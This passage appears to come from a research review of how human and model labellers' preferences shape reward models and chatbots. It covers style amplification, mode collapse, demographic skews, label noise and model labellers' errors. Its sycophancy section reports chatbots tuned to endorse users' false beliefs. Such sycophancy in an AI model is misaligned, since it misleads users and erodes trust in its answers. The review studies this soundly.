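Labellers favoured Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists, just as strongly. Yet the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62% in the smaller model and from 56% to 57% in the larger one, within the variation between training runs. One reason may be that Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the Markdown rate for length. If longer answers tend to contain more Markdown, part of the labellers' apparent preference for Markdown may have been a preference for length. The type of question may also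 largely determine whether a model uses Markdown, so training could change the rate only slightly. The tuned models still predicted labellers' choices better when the two answers differed in formatting, so the preference had not disappeared in training.

It is also unclear how much of the extra length is a skew, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that we can't determine this from preference labels alone, since a trait that really improves answers and a trait that all labellers overvalue by the same amount produce identical votes.

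Models may pick up a confident tone in a similar way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Crowd workers also missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned on human preferences, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many ways besides their preference training.

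### Style in reward models

Amplification could also begin inside the reward model, before that model influences any chatbot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how four reward models responded to five traits in answers: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. All four models were trained on the same public collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

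To isolate each trait, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions per trait to exaggerate it. GPT-4o then rewrote the result without the trait, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. On average, the presence of a trait correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The reward models disagreed with the human preference on 39.4% of the pairs, a figure the researchers call the miscalibration rate.

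The paper concludes that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in human preferences. But humans supplied few of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled the first version of the collection:

| Source of the preference label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People (HelpSteer2) | 7,221 | 9% |
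| Listed as people (WildGuardMix) | 6,709 | 8% |

Even the last row is doubtful. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) created most of WildGuardMix's training answers by instructing language models to comply with a request or refuse it, then used GPT-4 to check the results. People labelled the test set and a sample of 500 training items. Liu and colleagues turned the training items into preferences by rule, favouring refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to benign ones. The human share of the collection is therefore closer to 9% than to 17%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version with about 5,000 fewer pairs, which hardly changes the share.

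The 65.5% figure thus mostly reflects ArmoRM's preferences rather than people's. The gap between −0.12 and +0.36 shows that the reward models differ from human judges on style, but they may have learned much of this difference from a machine labeller instead of enlarging a human preference. ArmoRM may in turn have learned its preferences from people, which this study could not detect.

Showing amplification also requires comparing the model's preferences with the training labels, which is difficult here. Ordinary answers differ in accuracy, detail and tone as well as style, so any one trait correlates only weakly with the choice between them. The rewritten pairs differ in little besides the trait being tested. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference for structured answers exactly would score a structured answer about 0.64 points higher and would choose it nearly every time if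 nothing else differed. Its choices would correlate strongly with structure even though it had not enlarged the preference.

The reward models agreed with people best on structure, even though it was the trait with the large imbalance in the training data. The miscalibration rate was 12.6% for structure and above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward models' preferences by changing their training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer, and trained the models to prefer the other one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not overvalued structure or sycophancy relative to people, so the new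 examples pushed them too far against both. With only 100 pairs per trait, the smaller changes are uncertain.

### Familiar text and repetitive answers

Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a tuned chatbot may tell the same joke five times. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute it partly to labellers' taste for familiar text. They assume that

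reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)

where α is the strength of that taste and the original model's probability stands for how familiar a text is. Inserting this into the formula for the tuned model gives

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. Suppose the original model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5, and training changes the shares to about 92%, 7% and 1%. A slight preference among labellers for the familiar joke is enough to cause this, because the jokes are otherwise equally good.

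To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated by people. They measured how strongly the answers' probabilities under an untuned model predicted their helpfulness ratings. They estimated α at 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another, and neither result is plausibly due to chance. But more probable answers may also be clearer or better organised, and matching on correctness doesn't rule this out.

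These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If the reward depends on the average, α has to be divided by the number of tokens. For an answer of 200 tokens with β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.03 instead of 6.7. The tuned model would still favour familiar answers, but much less strongly than it would with an exponent of 6.7.

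Preference labels may also not be the main cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and measured how predictable their short stories were to an unrelated model. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and has not yet seen any preference labels. Stories by the Zephyr models were 24.9% less surprising per token after that stage and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. DPO still had some effect, because the stories became increasingly predictable to each family's own fully trained model during that stage.

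Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models judge pairs of stories. Training raised each model's estimated preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, if at all, although an increase of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. A larger increase would have been likely if preference training had taught the models a general preference for familiar text. However, these models were chatbots, and a reward model might behave differently.

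Other results conflict. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, the sampled answers all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. This is weak evidence of harm, because those questions have correct answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce too much variety, and that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety towards the desired level.

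### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can grow through the same mechanism. Shapira and colleagues define it as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Tuning increases it when answers that agree with the user tend to have higher rewards than answers that correct the user. Only the difference in average reward matters when tuning is gentle, but under strong tuning a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have the higher average.

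Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference to the labels by averaging ln(p / (1 − p)) over pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting, where p is the chance that labellers prefer the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when most votes favour agreement. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreement gets 54% of the votes overall, but the average is slightly negative (−0.09), so gentle tuning would make the chatbot less sycophantic.

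Labellers may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

To measure how often agreeing with a user gets a higher reward, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions, especially when there were more answers to choose from, but less common on the rest. A chatbot fully tuned against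 a reward model was more sycophantic overall than before tuning.

The experiment supports the claim that rewards affect behaviour, but it doesn't test whether labellers affect rewards, because the researchers changed no labels. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Experiments with deliberately corrupted preference labels test the labellers' influence more directly.

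### When training shrinks a skew

A skew that labellers share is more likely to reach the model than one person's habit. A chatbot is trained without information about who cast each vote, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that it can therefore learn the labellers' average preference but not their individual departures from it. Opposite habits in a balanced pool therefore cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that working conditions can push many labellers in the same direction at once, and those shifts do not cancel out.

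To copy a skew, the model must also be able to detect what triggers it. A word, a dialect or a long answer is visible in the text, so the model can learn a skew tied to any of these. But if labellers become stricter late in the day, a model that sees only the text can't learn when to be strict, so it averages their morning and evening standards. Something similar probably happened in Kern and colleagues' experiment, where models trained on different versions of the hate speech task agreed with each other more than the labels did.

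Random errors also weaken a preference. If a fifth of the votes in the earlier example were coin tosses, labellers would choose the favoured style 54% of the time instead of 55%, and tuning at β = 0.1 would raise that share to 83% instead of 88%. But random errors weaken the preference for accurate answers too, so careless labelling does not protect against a bias towards style.

Strengthening the pull towards the original model has a similar drawback. Suppose labellers prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 80% of the time, and the original model is correct half the time. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would almost always be correct, but a style that labellers prefer 55% of the time would appear in 88% of its answers. At β = 1, the style would appear in only 55% of answers, but the model would be correct only 80% of the time. At β = 0.5, the style would appear in 60% of answers and the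 model would be correct 94% of the time. A developer can therefore limit amplification while keeping much of the benefit, provided labellers prefer correct answers much more strongly than they prefer the style.

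## Preference labels and the chatbots trained on them

Testing whether labellers shape a chatbot requires training the same model on different people's labels and comparing the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

The researchers had a language model with no safety filtering answer questions and remarks about gender, many of them hostile. To widen the range of views, they told the model to write some answers as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. They chose 1,761 answers for people to rate and translated these answers into German for the German participants.

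Each person rated five randomly drawn answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. The paper calls these figures percentage differences in the ratings, which makes the gaps sound larger than they are. For example, if half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. The analysis accounted for some raters being stricter than others, unlike the one Maurer and colleagues corrected.

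### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues trained their models with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, but the participants had rated answers one at a time. The researchers therefore paired the answers, treating the better-rated one in each pair as accepted and the other as rejected. The paper describes this step only briefly.

They trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using versions without the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers, from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Two experts checked 50 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini averaged 85%. In the table, a point is one hundredth of the scale.

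| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher |
| White people's instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower |

All three differences were statistically significant. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so the amount of data cannot explain the results. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points relative to the untrained models.

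Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but higher ratings alone should not affect a model trained on pairs of answers, because adding a point to every answer leaves their order unchanged. The groups must have ranked some answers differently, or their datasets must have differed in some other way.

Each person rated only five answers, so the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Unless the researchers matched the answers, an equally large set of ratings from white participants would have covered many answers that the Black participants didn't rate. The experiment may therefore have changed the texts as well as the labels. All seven models also learned from the same few groups of people, so their similar results don't show that new participants would produce the same differences.

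The scoring is also a problem because a model trained on Black participants' ratings may have learned a different idea of emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini would score lower. No Black or conservative participants judged the finished models. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of ratings can change a chatbot's behaviour, but not that everyone would think one group's ratings make it better.

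### Keeping every rating

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Labels per answer | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | About three | 24.2 points |
| Average, rounded to the nearest option | One | 22.9 points |
| Majority vote | One | 15.8 points |
| One person's rating | One | 14.6 points |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | One, for about 15% of answers | 3.9 points |

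Toxicity fell 53% more with all the ratings kept than with majority voting. The paper concludes that disagreement carries useful information and that voting suppresses minority views.

The datasets differed in size, however, and the paper doesn't mention correcting for this. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many labels as voting. Only about 260 answers had unanimous ratings, which could easily explain why using only those answers gave the weakest result. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging, like voting, left one label per answer and still worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

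Majority voting probably did badly because three people choosing among five options often pick three different ones. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was often just one person's rating, whereas an average uses all three. But averaging, like voting, removes the record of who disagreed, so the comparison is better evidence for using every rating than for showing the model the disagreement itself.

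A similar question arises over the number of points on the rating scale. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 22.5 for a three-point version and 19.8 for a binary one, which makes the five-point reduction 22% larger than the binary one. All the raters had used five points, however, and the researchers created the shorter scales afterwards by merging options and, for the binary version, dropping neutral ratings. About three fifths of the gap between the five-point and binary results appeared at the step that removed those ratings. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" also creates ties, which leave fewer pairs with a clear winner. Smaller datasets could therefore explain much of this result, and the experiment can't show how people would have answered if given only two options.

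The training method also affected how much toxicity fell. On the combined ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better-scoring ones, lowered it by 2.0 points.

### Older and younger labellers

In Ali and colleagues' data, age had a clear effect only on helpfulness ratings, which were lower among people aged 51 to 60. Age mattered more in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study by the recruitment platform Prolific. In that study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and picked the better one.

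Across the 28 models tested, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these differences mean little, because many of the models had nearly equal scores and a small change in score could move them several places.

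Petrova and colleagues did not train a model on these choices. A reward model trained mostly on young labellers' choices would probably favour a different style of conversation from one trained on older labellers' choices. Prolific has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers should recruit labellers carefully, although it has published the data.

### Choices that people do not recognise

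All these experiments assume that a label records a judgement the labeller would recognise later. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that what they chose has been secretly swapped for the alternative. In the original psychology experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces, and 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time.

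Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose the better chatbot answer in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page swapped in the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people pointed out none.

In 42 of the missed swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected, such as praising a list of steps that only that answer contained. In another 69, they described the answer they had originally chosen. The reasons in the other 71 were too vague to match with either answer.

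The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are arbitrary. The 69 cases in which the reason fitted the original choice suggest that some participants remembered it and either overlooked the swap or did not report it. In ordinary labelling, the first choice goes into the dataset without being swapped. Professional platforms also often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice. The exact rate is also uncertain because there were only 50 participants. Showing people the same pairs again a week later would measure more directly how often they change their minds.

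### Reversed labels and reward models

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 preference pairs published by Anthropic, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two small reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The main measure was the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in a test set. Wu estimated that reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, while the larger model's gap halved at 32.6%.

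Standard accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose labellers prefer answer 1 to answer 2 80% of the time, which gives answer 1 a score lead of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, answer 1 wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons, and its lead falls to 0.75. Answer 1 still has the higher score, so accuracy stays the same.

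A smaller lead isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer can offset it by weakening the pull towards the original model (β). But the reversed labels also changed which answers won. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels about 20% of the test pairs.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the chosen answers improved, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, selection was no better than picking at random. But a developer would have noticed that extreme case, because accuracy had also fallen to chance.

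Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People may misremember close choices most often. Wu found that language models acting as judges were more easily misled when their preference was weak, but doesn't report this comparison for the human participants.

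Random errors in the labels also made the smaller model favour longer answers more strongly. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed. When labels are a less reliable guide to quality, a model may rely more on an easy clue such as length, so noise can indirectly strengthen a preference for a style.

### Confident wording and unchecked facts

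A labeller can be sure of a choice and still misjudge an answer's accuracy. To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers then marked the errors, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers counted fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

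Labellers' overall impression of an answer also seems to influence how they judge its individual qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written to a different question. Crowd workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also rated them less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the question.

When other workers gave each answer a single quality score, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors much less. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward it more for avoiding refusals than for avoiding factual errors.

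Asking labellers to check facts may help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later project by the developers of the Skywork preference collection, compared three labelling procedures. The same labellers used each procedure on a different set of preference pairs. The developers then measured how much the new labels improved a reward model that averaged 71.0 on standard tests.

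| What labellers received | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that pair, both written by a language model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, other language models and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Under the strictest procedure, labellers had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Before the new labelling, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs scored within 0.6 points of each other. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to the choice of pairs, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be explained that way.

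The labellers' beliefs and backgrounds stayed the same, so the improvement must have come mainly from the procedure, unless the labellers got better with practice. The comparison covers only the first round of a longer process, and the developers were evaluating their own method. Several of the tests reward correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where checking helps most. Looking things up would help less in judging which of two jokes is funnier. The language models' suggestions could also introduce their own bias.

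### Time, unclear criteria and strain

Checking facts takes time, so labellers who are paid by the task or have to meet a quota have a reason to skip it. Even without a quota, people may work quickly. Ali and colleagues expected their survey to take 15 minutes, but the median participant finished in about ten. That included reading a consent form and five definitions, then giving 25 ratings.

Unclear criteria are another problem. In Petrova and colleagues' study, people declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when they judged the models overall, but in 65% when they judged them on "trust, ethics and safety". Many may not have known how to apply that criterion, or an ordinary conversation may give little evidence about a model's ethics. If a project doesn't allow ties on such a question, many of its labels will be guesses or repeat the labeller's overall impression.

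The evidence on fatigue comes mostly from other kinds of labelling, such as the hate speech and sentiment projects described earlier. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress and distressing material could also change which chatbot answers people prefer. It predicts that labellers under strain will favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional support, and that chatbots trained on their choices will respond the same way to distressed users.

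The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data. The evidence it cites for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who spend their days looking at violent or abusive material. Little is known about strain among people who rank chatbot answers, though some may also moderate content or read conversations about abuse and self-harm.

The paper gives an example of how a small change in labelling could affect a model. If people make a fifth of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% gives sympathetic answers a reward lead of about 0.12. Under the tuning formula with β at 0.1, that lead would raise their share of the model's answers from 50% to about 77%. The figures for strain are invented, so the calculation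 shows only that a modest effect could matter.

A company could test the idea directly by checking whether each labeller's choices change during a shift or after a run of distressing conversations, while controlling for changes in topic and guideline. Outsiders usually can't do this because they lack the labellers' work histories. The paper's proposed pilot would test public models for the predicted style, but finding it would not show that strain had caused it.

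### Why chatbots say "delve"

In 2024, Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT overused "delve" because of its labellers. The word is common in Nigerian business English, and AI companies have hired many workers in Africa. This explanation needs separate evidence for two claims: that labellers' preferences made the chatbot use such words more often, and that those preferences came from African varieties of English.

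In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward used Meta's Llama to identify words that preference training may have made more common. When people compared versions of the same text, they systematically preferred versions that contained certain of these words. Even a slight preference could be enough to make a chatbot overuse a word, because tuning can greatly amplify it.

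An earlier study by the same researchers, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, was less conclusive. Its comparison of models was consistent with an effect of preference training, but its participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other overused words. Some may already have associated "delve" with chatbots, which would make their reactions a poor guide to those of the original labellers.

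The evidence for an African origin is weaker. The labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI may have hired different people for later models, so an African origin remains possible. But a preference for formal words isn't limited to one region. The labellers in Hosking and colleagues' study were all native English speakers recruited through Prolific, and the complexity of an answer's language correlated at 0.53 with its quality score.

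Labellers may also influence vocabulary before anyone ranks an answer, because they write some of the examples that chatbots first learn to imitate. Preference labels therefore probably explain part of the overuse of words like "delve", but the link with Nigerian English remains a guess. To test it, researchers could have Nigerian and American labellers rank the same answers, train a copy of the same model on each group's choices, and compare how often the two copies use these words.

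### Whose opinions reward models match

Another way to look for labellers' influence is to compare a reward model's scores with the opinions of different groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys. Elle then converted each question's scores into shares that add up to 100% and compared them with the share of people in each of 60 demographic groups who had chosen each answer.

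How closely the opinions matched depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, which contained people's conversations with chatbots, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. However, the models tended to rank the demographic groups similarly. On the survey questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67.

The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views. The order of income groups was very consistent, with a correlation of 0.91, but the order of education levels was less so, at 0.42.

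The method may have produced some of this pattern. If a reward model scores two answers almost equally, the opinion split calculated from those scores will be close to 50/50. That split will match an evenly divided group better than a group in which 90% agree, even if the model has learned nothing about either group. Comparing each group's answers with an even split would show how much of the ranking this explains.

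The similarity between models also does not show that labellers caused the pattern, because Elle did not retrain any model on different labels. The models may have learned similar opinions in pretraining. At least one, UltraRM, comes from a project that created its preference pairs with automatic methods instead of human labellers. Most of the results date from 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

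Elle also tried describing a demographic group in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer as a woman would. This had little effect, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect a particular group's views will therefore probably have to change the training data, not just the prompt.

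## Language models as labellers

Models supplied more than four fifths of the preference labels in the Skywork collection described earlier. They now take part in labelling in three ways. A model may label texts without anyone checking the result. It may suggest labels for a person to confirm or correct, which is called pre-labelling. Its labels, rankings or written answers may also become training data for another model.

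### Where models label well

Language models label text quickly and cheaply. In *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), three commercial models each answered 121,594 requests within two days. If each text goes in a separate request, a model also can't get tired or judge one text against the previous one, as human labellers do.

On fairly objective tasks, models often match or beat crowd workers. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists natural language inference and finding names in a text among these tasks, but notes that models have struggled more with subjective ones. Wang and Song's three models were at least 99.9% accurate when a text stated somebody's occupation outright.

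Models can also help estimate what a group of people thinks on average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of each target group had judged for themselves. They asked models, and other people, what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. A single answer from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate. For women's views, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

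That is a modest standard, because the average of five members' labels is typically off by about 22 percentage points when a group is evenly divided. A project that can afford 50 labels per text would still do better to ask people. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, because the training data contains little about them.

### Labels from memory

A model's wide knowledge can produce bad labels. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 celebrities. They told the models to use only the text, and to answer "cannot determine" if it gave no evidence.

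When a text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, all three models followed the text. When the text gave no evidence, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always declined to give an occupation, age or country. But GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time, age 14.9% and country 6.8%. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer after reading only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. It never did this when the same texts used invented names, so the famous name must have been the cause.

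Of the 359 labels that the texts didn't support, 354 were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would miss almost all of these errors. The error rate for occupation labels was 26.5% for musicians but 13.9% for people in film and television, which could distort a comparison between the two groups.

Adding one sentence to the instructions could make the problem worse. Promising a bonus for every definite answer raised the rate of unsupported occupation labels from 17.0% to 29.3%. Warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators raised it to 25.7%, even though such a warning is meant to encourage care. The other two models stayed at or near zero throughout, so this is a fault of one model rather than of model labellers in general. Replacing names with a placeholder eliminated the problem. So did a reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name,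 but the reminder also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% where the text did give evidence.

### Too harsh, too lenient or too neutral

Models can also lean towards or away from sensitive labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open models with 7 billion parameters for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that seem acceptable instead of accurate ones. The tests used six sets of tweets and four versions of the instructions. The table shows results with the plainest version for hate speech (500 tweets) and views on abortion (280 tweets).

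| Labeller | Labelled hate speech | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Labelled as against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference labels) | 43.0% | – | – | 67.5% |
| Zephyr | 43.0% | 31.6% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 75.2% | 5.1% | 60.4% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.6% | 6.5% | 53.3% | 43.9% |

Switching from Zephyr to Mistral would raise the measured rate of hate speech by 32 percentage points on the same tweets. By comparison, the five screen layouts in Kern and colleagues' experiment changed human labellers' rate by at most 7 points. Zephyr's total looks perfect only because it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones.

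All three models understated opposition to abortion, by 24 to 40 percentage points, and overused the neutral label. None of the four versions of the instructions corrected the errors for every model. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure for opposition from 43.9% to 37.1%, which was further from the correct figure.

The models clearly made errors, but social desirability is only one possible explanation. These are small, older models, and some may have chosen "neutral" because they couldn't work out the writer's position from a short tweet. Kotte acknowledges that the models differ in too many ways to identify which part of their training caused the errors.

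The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that models' labelling biases tend to have the same direction across datasets and prompts. It cites a 2025 study in which different models showed distinct political leanings when labelling media bias.

Models may be even less dependable in languages with less training data. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort 5,000 Bangla comments into categories such as harassment, violence and not hateful. The prompt gave the model one of 21 identities, such as female, Hindu or politician. Labels changed with the identity and with the wording of the instructions, and larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of only 42.4% when told it was a politician.

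Hasan and colleagues count any change of label between identities as bias. But men and women may actually judge some comments differently, so the test is better evidence that the labels are unstable than that they are skewed in a particular direction.

### Why more labels do not cancel a model's errors

If several labellers judge the same text, averaging removes only part of their error. Amin and colleagues express this as

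expected squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

where k is the number of labels, μ is the error that the labellers share, V is how much individual labels vary around that shared error, and γ is the correlation between those variations. Only the last term shrinks as labels are added.

People have different histories and make different mistakes, so V is usually large for a crowd and the last term matters. A model's labels all come from the same training, and it gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same text and instructions, much as one very consistent person would. V is then small and μ makes up most of the error, so averaging more labels from the same model helps little. Amin and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model improved its estimates only modestly.

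Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of ρ, the models are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), it was 0.206, and ten models were worth about 3.5. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth fewer than five.

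All nine models were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. About half of these shared errors came from overusing the label "contradiction", so the errors were also skewed in the same direction. People might also disagree with the reference label on some of the 51 items.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that some shared errors remained after changes to the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. High agreement between model labellers is therefore even weaker evidence of correct labels than high agreement between people.

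### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model's labels resemble one group's views, a developer might try to correct this by describing a different labeller in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this demographic prompting on 23 open models. It compared the models' ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate texts were with those of real people, including POPQUORN participants.

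When the models were given no profile, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models trained to follow instructions scored an average of 0.047 higher with white participants than with Black participants. Smaller groups supplied fewer ratings, which makes them harder to match, but these models remained closest to white participants after the researchers corrected for this.

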